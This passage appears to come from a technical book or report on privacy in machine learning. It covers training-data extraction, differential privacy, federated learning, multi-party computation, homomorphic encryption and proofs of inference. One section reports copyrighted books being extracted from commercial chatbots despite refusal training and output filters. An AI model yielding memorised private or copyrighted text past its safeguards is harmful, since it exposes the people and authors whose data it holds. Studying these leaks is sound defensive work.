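The model started memorising the number in its first pass through the data, long before it showed any sign of overtraining. Two standard remedies for overtraining made no real difference. Carlini and colleagues could still extract the number after compressing the model to about a third of the size of the compressed training text, so the model wasn't simply storing that text.

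They also tested real secrets, using emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that a US regulator had published. They trained a separate model on each sender's messages and extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers within hours. Their program built each number digit by digit, always extending the most probable beginning, because trying every possible card number would have taken 4,100 years on one graphics processor. Google adopted the exposure test for Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails.

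### Books from large language models

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024, has more than 100,000 times as many weights as that small model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B and 13 other models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right about once in 200 tries, so they counted a passage as memorised if its probability was above one in 1,000.

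Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book, and it reproduced nearly the whole of the *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. This cannot be inferred from the model's average memorisation rate, which was about 0.6 per cent of passages in the collection the books came from. In a novel published after the model was trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the test, which is good evidence that the test detects memorisation and not lucky guesses.

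Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and often filter the output too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still extracted copyrighted text from four commercial models available in mid-2025. Two of them supplied it without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Most experiments recovered a tenth of the book or less, but one model produced nearly all of two books still in copyright.

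A model can reproduce a text exactly without having memorised it, since some sentences are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by giving it the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8 per cent of comparable passages that were not in it. Roughly a quarter of the matches from the training data were therefore predictable text. Studies that count short matches without such a comparison overstate memorisation.

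### A survey with coins

Deleting card numbers before training would help, but Carlini and colleagues note that no filter can recognise every secret in every format. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training, whatever the record contains, so it does not depend on recognising secrets.

Brundage and colleagues illustrated differential privacy in 2020 with a hypothetical survey that asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

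Someone who has cheated reports "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and someone who hasn't reports "yes" with probability ¼. A "yes" is three times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, so it is some evidence of cheating, but anyone who reports "yes" can attribute the answer to the coin.

The researcher can still estimate the share of people who have cheated. If that share is t, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + t/2. If 350 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate for t is 20 per cent, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. With only ten people, the typical error would be about 30 points, which is too large for the survey to be useful.

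The general definition, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) give it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, is:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

M is any procedure that involves chance, such as the survey or the training of a model. The datasets d and d′ differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value sets a stricter limit. In the survey, the probabilities differ by a factor of at most 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Delta (δ), which is zero in the survey, allows a small chance that the limit fails. For training, Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ below one divided by the number of records.

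This definition also limits membership inference. Take an attacker who thinks it equally likely that Anna's record was or wasn't in the training data. Seeing the trained model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, if δ is small enough to ignore. The attacker's confidence, and the accuracy of any attack on such even cases, can therefore be at most:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| Privacy budget (ε) | Highest possible accuracy of membership inference |
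|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 1.1 (the coin survey) | 75.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the limit that differential privacy guarantees on the accuracy of membership inference is almost useless. Shokri and colleagues' attack was right 94 per cent of the time against models trained without differential privacy, and the guarantee would still allow an attack that did much better.

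### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy guarantees that the result would be nearly as likely without Anna's record, but people may still be able to infer things about her. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that finds a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic risk of disease. Anyone who sees that trait in a stranger can guess at the stranger's genetic risk, even if the stranger was never in the data. The link is a fact about the whole population, and a model that did not capture such facts would be useless. Similarly, if the coin survey shows that 90 per cent of people in one village cheat on their taxes, every villager is under suspicion, including those who refused to take part.

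The guarantee may not prevent model inversion either. Suppose a developer trains a facial recognition system on 50 photographs of Anna and counts each photograph as one record. No single photograph affects the average much, so the system can learn Anna's face without exceeding the privacy budget. To protect Anna, the developer would have to treat all 50 photographs as one record, and the system would then struggle to recognise her.

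### Clipping, noise and a running total

Abadi and colleagues trained neural networks under a privacy budget by changing the ordinary training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their version, known as DP-SGD, repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random sample of the training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a limit C, scale it down to C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
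4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C.
5. Divide by the sample size and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. With C = 1 and σ = 4, one person's record can change a number in the sum by at most 1, while the noise typically changes it by about 4. But if 600 examples each change the same number by 0.1 in the same direction, their total of 60 is much larger than the noise. The model can therefore learn what many records have in common but very little that appears in only one.

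The total privacy loss that can be proved for a training run depends on the method used to add up the losses from each step. Abadi and colleagues considered a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, in which each step used about 1 per cent of the examples. The best earlier method gave ε = 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26 for the same run. This lowered the proven limit on the accuracy of membership inference from 99.99 to 78 per cent, with no change to the training.

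The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and wrote all the other training records. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues found that mainly large technology companies had the expertise to use such techniques. Free software libraries now clip the gradients, add the noise and track the privacy loss.

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) describes another method, private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), which uses the same kind of voting as the poisoning defence that trains several models on separate data. The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each part in the ordinary way. The teachers then vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, and a program adds noise to the vote counts before picking the winning label. The developer trains a "student"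 model on the newly labelled examples and puts only the student into use.

In PATE, each person's record reaches only one teacher model, so it can change only one vote. In the paper's experiments, the noise was around 20 votes, and each label added at most 0.1 to the privacy loss (epsilon). A simple analysis puts the total loss at 5.8 for 100 labels and about 26 for 1,000. The student model therefore has to learn from few labels, although the paper also develops a tighter analysis. PATE also requires suitable public examples, which may not exist for data such as medical scans.

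### Lost accuracy

Noise and clipping make models less accurate. With ε = 8, Abadi and colleagues' networks classified 97 per cent of handwritten digits correctly but only 73 per cent of the small CIFAR-10 photographs. By 2022 other researchers had raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 81.4 per cent at the same ε, using a larger network and much larger samples. At ε = 1 they reached 56.4 per cent. The same kind of network scores more than 95 per cent without privacy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96 per cent at ε = 1, but its method protects only the photographs, not their labels, which may be acceptable for labels such as "cat" and "truck" but not for diagnoses.

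The leading example among language models is VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that Google released in 2025. Google trained it with DP-SGD from the start, with ε = 2 (*VaultGemma*, 2025). Its developers tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. The table compares VaultGemma with a recent Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

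| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a likely ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers describe it as about as useful as the non-private models of roughly five years earlier. Narrowing the gap takes a lot of computing power. The noise added at each training step doesn't grow with the sample, so a larger sample reduces its effect. VaultGemma's samples contained about 518,000 pieces of text each. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for how a private model's quality depends on its size, the computing power and the privacy budget. The VaultGemma team used a refined version of these formulas to predict the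 model's final loss to within 1 per cent. Developers can therefore estimate how much computing power a larger private model would need before building it.

Private training harms general knowledge most. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model from 2021 on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI products and related topics that mostly didn't exist when the model was first trained. They then had it write articles on those subjects and used a program to check each claim. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent of the claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 per cent. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at the stricter ε = 8, so the stricter model had apparently learned nothing useful from the new articles. It made up facts rather than leaving out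 the ones it hadn't learned.

Differential privacy treats a rare fact and a secret the same way, because both appear in only a few records. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it at all. This would be a serious problem for a hospital that wanted a model to learn about an unusual drug reaction.

One way to limit the damage is to train a model on public text in the ordinary way and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive data. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably disturb their model's existing knowledge. But the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and text from the public web also contains personal information. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

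### Budgets too loose to mean much

Many private models have budgets of 5, 8 or more, where the limit on the accuracy of membership inference is close to 100 per cent. Defenders of such budgets point out that ε is only an upper limit on the leak, which may be far smaller. Carlini and colleagues repeated their planted-number experiment using DP-SGD. At ε = 5.26, the number's exposure fell from 31 to 1.8. It was still only 2.8 when the noise was so slight that ε was a billion, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The model's loss with that little noise was 1.26, compared with 1.17 without protection.

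Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, separated the effects of clipping and noise. They fine-tuned four small language models on data that contained email addresses and phone numbers, some appearing once and others up to 50 times. They then gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number. The table gives the number of repetitions at which they first recovered at least half of the addresses and numbers.

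| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | Never | Never | Never |

Noor and colleagues did not recover a single value from any of the models trained with both clipping and noise. Clipping alone only delayed the leaks. The evidence is limited for values that appeared 50 times, because there were only 80 of them. By the same rule as for clean red-team trials, finding no leaks among 80 values shows only that fewer than about 4 per cent of similar values would leak. They also found that membership scores did not reliably identify which values an attacker could extract, so a developer can't use these scores to pick out the people at risk.

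Even a loose privacy budget can protect a secret that is hard to guess. Suppose a single training record contains a random nine-digit number. Without that record, an attacker's first guess would be right one time in a billion. With ε = 8, the guarantee allows that chance to rise by a factor of about 3,000, plus δ. If δ is 0.00001, the chance is still at most about one in 77,000. So a budget that would allow someone to work out almost for certain that Anna was a patient can still protect her card number.

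With a privacy budget (ε) of 8, a developer has no useful proof that attackers can't tell whether a record was in the training data, and relies instead on known attacks failing. Readers of such a claim should ask for the attack results as well as the value of ε.

### One person's record in a pile of text

Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so whoever applies it must decide what counts as a record. In a medical table, a record can be one patient's row. Text has no such rows, and for VaultGemma a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A long document about Anna would fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately.

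Both ε and δ grow with the number of records in a group. If Anna's letter appears in seven sequences, ε for the letter is 7 × 2 = 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. For an address that appears 50 times in the training data of a model with ε = 5, ε would be 250. The theorem therefore gave no useful guarantee for the most repeated values in the study by Noor and colleagues, though none of them leaked.

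Removing duplicates before training helps, but the same phone number can still appear in a hundred different documents. Where possible, a better solution is to treat everything from one person as a single record and clip that person's total contribution. A company that makes phone keyboards can do this because it knows which messages came from which account, and it can also keep the raw data on users' devices. Developers who train on web pages can't, since other people may have written most of the text about Anna, and nobody has a list of the pages that mention her.

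## Training and running models on data that stays hidden

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals about its training data, but the developer still collects that data and can read it. A hospital that runs its patients' notes through a model on a rented server similarly exposes them to the server's operator. Researchers have developed several ways to train or run a model without giving any one party the data. The overhead ranges from a little extra communication to a 100,000-fold slowdown.

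### Federated learning

In federated learning the data stays where it is, on phones or in hospitals, and a central server sends the model to it:

1. The server picks some of the participants and sends them the current weights.
2. Each participant trains the model for a few steps on its own data.
3. Each sends back an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, counting participants with more data more heavily, and adds the average to the weights.
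5. The server starts again with a new selection, often for thousands of rounds.

If participant k has nₖ of the n records in a round and sends the update Δₖ, the new weights are:

w′ = w + Σ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Suppose one hospital has 3,000 records and its update would raise a weight by 0.04, and another has 1,000 and its update would lower the same weight by 0.02. The server raises the weight by 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.025.

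The updates still leak data. A unit in the first layer of a network computes z, the weighted sum of the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ plus a constant b, which training also adjusts. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with z, the gradient for each weight is g times its input, and the gradient for b is g. For a patient's record of (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and g = 0.5, the weight gradients are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20, and the gradient for b is 0.5. Anyone who sees these gradients can divide the first three by the last to recover the record exactly.

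When an update covers many records, this division usually gives a blend of them. But in 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han of MIT rebuilt photographs from small batches by adjusting random images until their gradient matched the one a participant had sent. A dishonest server can do better by choosing weights that make each unit respond to only one record. Federated learning therefore does not guarantee privacy on its own, as Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020.

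### Masks that cancel

The server needs only the sum of the participants' updates. Secure aggregation, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in a practical form in 2017, lets it compute that sum without seeing any individual update. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

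Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe have updates of 5, 8 and 3, and they do arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Anna and Ben agree on the number 37, Anna and Chloe on 64, and Ben and Chloe on 12.

- Anna sends 5 + 37 + 64 = 106, which becomes 6.
- Ben sends 8 − 37 + 12 = −17, which becomes 83.
- Chloe sends 3 − 64 − 12 = −73, which becomes 27.

The server adds 6, 83 and 27 to get 116, which is 16 modulo 100. This is the true sum because each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel.

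If Chloe's phone loses its connection before she sends anything, her masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 89 instead of 13. Participants therefore split the secrets behind their masks among the others beforehand, so that a large enough group can remove the masks of anyone who drops out. They also each add a second, private mask. Without it, a server could falsely report that Chloe had dropped out, collect her masks, and read her update when it arrived.

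Secure aggregation cannot protect a participant if the server secretly controls all the others, because the server can subtract their updates from the sum. Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to catch, because the server can't inspect individual updates. The sum can still reveal something about individuals, so developers often add the clipping and noise used in differential privacy.

Federated learning is the only one of these methods with a long record of everyday use. Google began testing it in 2017 for word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In 2024 Google reported more than 30 such models in over 15 countries, all with differential privacy. Their privacy budgets (ε) ranged from about 1 to 14, so the formal guarantee was useful for some and nearly meaningless for others. In 2025 Google described training such models on imitation phone messages written by a larger model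 before training them on real ones, which leaves less to learn from the real messages.

### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. A common method is to split every number into random shares. To hide a 7, its owner picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 61, and gives it to party A. Party B gets 46, because 61 + 46 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Neither party can work out the 7 from its own share, since 61 could be a share of any number from 0 to 99, depending on the other share.

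Suppose the owner of another number, 5, splits it into 83 for A and 22 for B. The parties can now add the two secrets without exchanging a message:

- A adds 61 and 83 to get 144, which becomes 44.
- B adds 46 and 22 to get 68.

The shares 44 and 68 add up to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the right answer. Multiplying a secret by a weight that both parties know is just as easy, because each party multiplies its own share by the weight.

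Multiplying two secrets x and y takes some preparation. The parties first obtain shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. They then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which give nothing away because a and b are random, and compute shares of:

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

This works because d and e are now public, so the only remaining operations on secrets are additions and multiplications by known numbers. It requires one exchange of messages.

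A ReLU takes much more work, because the parties have to determine whether a secret number is positive. Suppose 0 to 49 stand for themselves and 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If A's share is 61, the secret number could be 7 (if B's share is 46) or −7 (if B's share is 32). It is positive or zero if B's share lies between 39 and 88, a range that only A can work out. The parties must compare B's share with the limits of that range without disclosing either. They do this bit by bit, with many secret multiplications and several rounds of messages, and then multiply the result by the original number.

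Matrix multiplication takes most of the time when a model runs normally, but in private inference the nonlinear steps do. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) describe this reversal in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and note that most research in the area tries to replace the nonlinear steps with faster approximations. Distance between the parties adds to the delay. If a computation needs 2,000 rounds and each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the parties spend 100 seconds waiting, however fast their computers are.

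Most of these systems also assume that the parties follow the rules, even if they try to learn the hidden data from what they receive. Protecting against parties that cheat takes considerably more computation and communication. Some systems run faster by adding a third server, but users then have to trust the servers not to combine the pieces they hold, which would reveal the data.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

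Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The client encrypts its input, the server computes on the encrypted numbers without being able to read them, and the client decrypts the result. A simplified scheme shows how this is possible. The client keeps a secret number p and encrypts a digit m as:

c = m + 10r + p·q

Here r is a small random number and q is a large one. To decrypt, the client divides c by p, takes the remainder, which is the noisy message m + 10r, and reads its last digit.

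With p = 10,007, r = 2 and q = 41, a 3 is encrypted as 410,310. With r = 4 and q = 29, a 2 is encrypted as 290,245. The server adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 700,555, which leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 10,007. The last digit of the remainder, 5, is the correct sum. If the server multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 966, and its last digit, 6, is the correct product.

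The noise has grown, though. The noisy messages were 23 and 42, and their product is 966. If the server multiplies by the encrypted 3 again, the noisy message becomes 22,218, which is larger than p, so the client gets a remainder of 2,204 and reads a 4 when the answer should end in 8. Noise grows slowly with addition and fast with multiplication, so the scheme can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

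The longest chain of multiplications in a computation, called its multiplicative depth, limits what can be computed on encrypted numbers. Computing x⁸ takes a depth of only three, by squaring x, then x², then x⁴. Practical schemes replace the integers with polynomials and control the noise by giving up part of the encrypted number's capacity after each multiplication. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of multiplications left then shrinks roughly in step with the remaining capacity. A larger initial capacity allows a deeper computation but makes every step slower.

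In 2009 Craig Gentry introduced bootstrapping, which gets around the limit. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a fresh encryption of the same number that allows further operations. Bootstrapping makes calculations of any depth possible, but it takes a lot of computation, so designers try to use it rarely.

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme that can only add, multiply and shift numbers around within a list. It therefore has to approximate functions such as ReLU and softmax with polynomials, which are accurate only over a limited range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that a wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, and therefore more multiplications in sequence. A few unusually large values inside a language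 model can thus slow down the whole computation. They set the ranges from sample texts and add a safety margin, but this can't guarantee that the values for every prompt will stay in range.

### From CryptoNets to language models

CryptoNets, which a Microsoft group published in 2016, showed that a neural network could run on encrypted data. It recognised handwritten digits with 98.95 per cent accuracy. The network had only 945 nonlinear units in two layers, and each squared its input because squaring takes a single multiplication. Each run took about 250 seconds but could process 4,096 images at once if they came from the same client.

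Its successors cut the delay. LoLa, from 2019, labelled one digit in 2.2 seconds with the same accuracy, but it labelled only 74 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and took 730 seconds for each. Other systems used homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and multi-party computation for the ReLUs. One of these, MiniONN, ran a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of ReLUs in 544 seconds in 2017, and Gazelle ran the same network in 12.9 seconds a year later. The network was about 82 per cent accurate, when ordinary networks already exceeded 95 per cent.

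None of these methods was close to training a model on the pooled fraud records of the rival banks. Stoica and colleagues noted in 2017 that multi-party computation suited simple calculations but added substantial overhead to training. They proposed that each bank do as much of the computation as possible on its own computers and use the joint protocol only for the rest. They added that secrecy would not be enough, because a bank may refuse to improve a model that its competitors will use. They suggested measuring how much worse the model gets without a bank's data, and giving noisier answers to banks that contribute little.

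In 2020 Brundage and colleagues wrote that the field had too few skilled developers and no standards for judging new privacy techniques. They recommended shared open-source tools and common benchmarks. The tools have since improved a great deal, but results are still hard to compare. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems for running transformers privately, published between 2022 and 2026. Of the 1,891 possible pairs, they found only one with directly comparable results, and that was a deliberate reimplementation. Some papers leave out preparation time or assume a very fast network, and some systems hide only the prompt while others also hide the weights. Das and colleagues also found that no system's headline speed-up came from better cryptography alone.

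The largest model in these studies with full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and by July 2026 none had exceeded that. A system with 16.4 billion weights uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token, and one with 70 billion encrypts only part of the computation. Das and colleagues also projected what the published methods would cost for larger models:

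| Method | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected time per token, 70 billion weights | Projected data sent per token, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with random numbers dealt in advance | 23–38 s | 2 minutes | 58 GB |
| Three servers holding shares | 164 s | 27 minutes | 21 GB |
| Two parties, shares and homomorphic encryption | 832 s | 2.3 hours | 18 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption only, 32 requests at once | 52 s | 7.6 minutes | Not projected |

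An unprotected model of that size takes tens of milliseconds per token, so these methods are 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Faster computers wouldn't shorten the time spent sending data, and sending 18 to 58 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 24 to 77 minutes. The first method also needs about 1.4 terabytes of random keys in advance, which take 20 minutes to send even on a fast local network.

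Homomorphic encryption has advanced quickly on graphics processors. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the first stage of Llama-3-8B, in which the model reads the prompt, in 43 seconds. Encoded for encrypted computing, the model would have filled 112 terabytes of memory, but they compressed the encoded weights about a hundredfold. Fan and colleagues ran the same stage for a 128-token prompt on a single processor in 366 seconds. In November 2026, You and colleagues reached 21.6 seconds on eight processors and 85.3 seconds on one.

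Those times cover only reading a short prompt, and writing the answer takes additional time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per output token for the same model. At that speed a 300-token answer would take about eight hours, which is too slow for a chatbot but would still allow an overnight analysis of a short medical record.

Several groups have designed chips just for encrypted computing. Jayashankar and colleagues found that ordinary graphics processors now match one of these designs, CraterLake, while ARK is up to 2.3 times as fast and Cinnamon, which uses several chips, up to 4.4 times as fast. The specialized chips are expensive and need the most advanced manufacturing. Even a fourfold gain would close only a small part of the speed gap between encrypted and unprotected models.

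### Proving which model gave an answer

Homomorphic encryption gives the client no assurance that the answer is correct. A provider could save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or an intruder could have replaced the weights file. A cryptographic proof of inference is meant to expose both:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone changes a single weight.
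2. It runs the model on the client's prompt and records the intermediate values.
3. It computes a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this answer.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment.

Checking a result can take far less computation than recomputing it. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C, and each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing C takes about 69 billion multiplications. The client can instead pick a random list of numbers r and check that A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 50 million. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Modern proofs extend this idea to the whole model, and the client needs only the commitment, not the tables.

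A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true, so a company can use one to prove which weights it used without revealing them.

*DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a full run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6 cents. It is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

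Solberg had to change the model to make this possible, because rounding can make two honest runs of an ordinary model differ. Sable uses an integer version of the model in which every rounding step is fixed. This version chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Two other models lost up to 1.7 points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Working modulo a prime could let a provider cheat, because numbers that differ by the prime look identical, just as 107 and 7 do modulo 100. The provider might report a total that is off by exactly the prime, so Sable also proves that each quantity is too small for this to happen.

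Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, hides the weights. Solberg describes it proving inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the same text.

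Developers have their own reasons to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the proofs can expose tampering by insiders, and that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

Checking random samples of the computation takes less work than checking all of it. If half of the work is wrong, each sample has an even chance of missing it, and 105 samples all miss it with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times to find a false proof that passes by chance would then succeed with a probability of about 1 in 2⁴¹. Song's system uses this calculation with three sets of 105 samples and works with the provider's unmodified model. Its guarantee is weaker, because at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work.

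Some shortcuts do not show up in the samples at all. A provider could set the model's internal values for the early part of a prompt to zero after the first few layers, which Song estimates would avoid about 70 per cent of the work of processing the prompt. Song considers this too exotic to guard against, but the savings might be large enough for a provider to try it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a still lighter method, which reveals the values along a sampled path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the client checks these values in about 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run of a sampled method on a model with 70 billion weights.

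The same tools can support an audit. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then proves the model's score without showing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, which is much harder to prove. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image network.

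### What each method hides

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Raw training records | The coordinating server | Each participant's update, which can reveal records; whatever the finished model memorised |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Individual updates | The server, unless it controls the other participants | The sum of the updates; whatever the finished model memorised |
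| Multi-party computation | Inputs, and the weights if the parties share them too | The other parties, if they don't pool their shares | The result; usually the size and shape of the computation |
| Homomorphic encryption | The client's prompt and the answer | The server running the model | The length of the prompt and answer, the choice of model, the running time; possible errors by the server |
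| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The weights | Whoever checks the proof | The prompt and answer, which the provider sees |

No single technique in the table provides every protection. A patient who wants a private answer and assurance that it came from the advertised model would need both encryption and a proof, both of which slow the computation. Secure enclaves are an alternative that runs at close to normal speed, but their users have to trust the chip.

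### If the mathematics fails

The random shares modulo 100 stay secret however much computing power an attacker has, as long as the parties don't collude. An attacker with enough computing power could break homomorphic encryption. Fan and colleagues rely on the difficulty of the ring learning with errors problem, which amounts to recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, but cryptographers believe it is because years of attempts to solve it have failed.

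In July 2026, such evidence proved unreliable for HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that expert reviewers had missed for years. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the discovery took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the attack halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving a 128-bit strength divides the attacker's work by 2⁶⁴.

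HAWK rests on a different problem, that of deciding whether two lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are the same grid in different orientations. Its co-designer Léo Ducas told Leiden University (2026) that the team wanted to explore "a completely new direction" in lattice-based cryptography. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme built on another problem. The attack is therefore not evidence against ring learning with errors, which many more people have studied for longer. But it shows that an AI system can now find in days what specialists overlooked for years, so a record of failed human attacks is weaker evidence of security than it was.

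Solving the underlying math problem would do more damage to encryption than to proofs. A proof checked in 2026 would still be sound if nobody could forge one at the time. But a server that had kept its clients' encrypted prompts from 2026 could then read them all, including medical questions that still matter to the people who asked them.

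## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The processor decrypts the data only inside the enclave and computes on it there, which avoids the long delays of computing on encrypted data. Engineers also call an enclave a trusted execution environment, and cloud companies sell the technology as confidential computing.

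Brundage and colleagues gave the example of iPhones that unlock by recognising a face, which keep the face data in a physically separate part of the phone. A phone's owner has the device in hand, but someone who sends data to a rented server needs another way to find out what is running there. In remote attestation, the server's hardware sends them a signed message identifying the software it is running.

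### One confidential query

Meta cannot read WhatsApp messages, because only the sender's and receiver's phones can decrypt them. It also wants to offer AI summaries of those messages, and the models are too big for a phone. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes how it uses enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) to do both. Suppose Anna asks for a summary of 40 unread messages:

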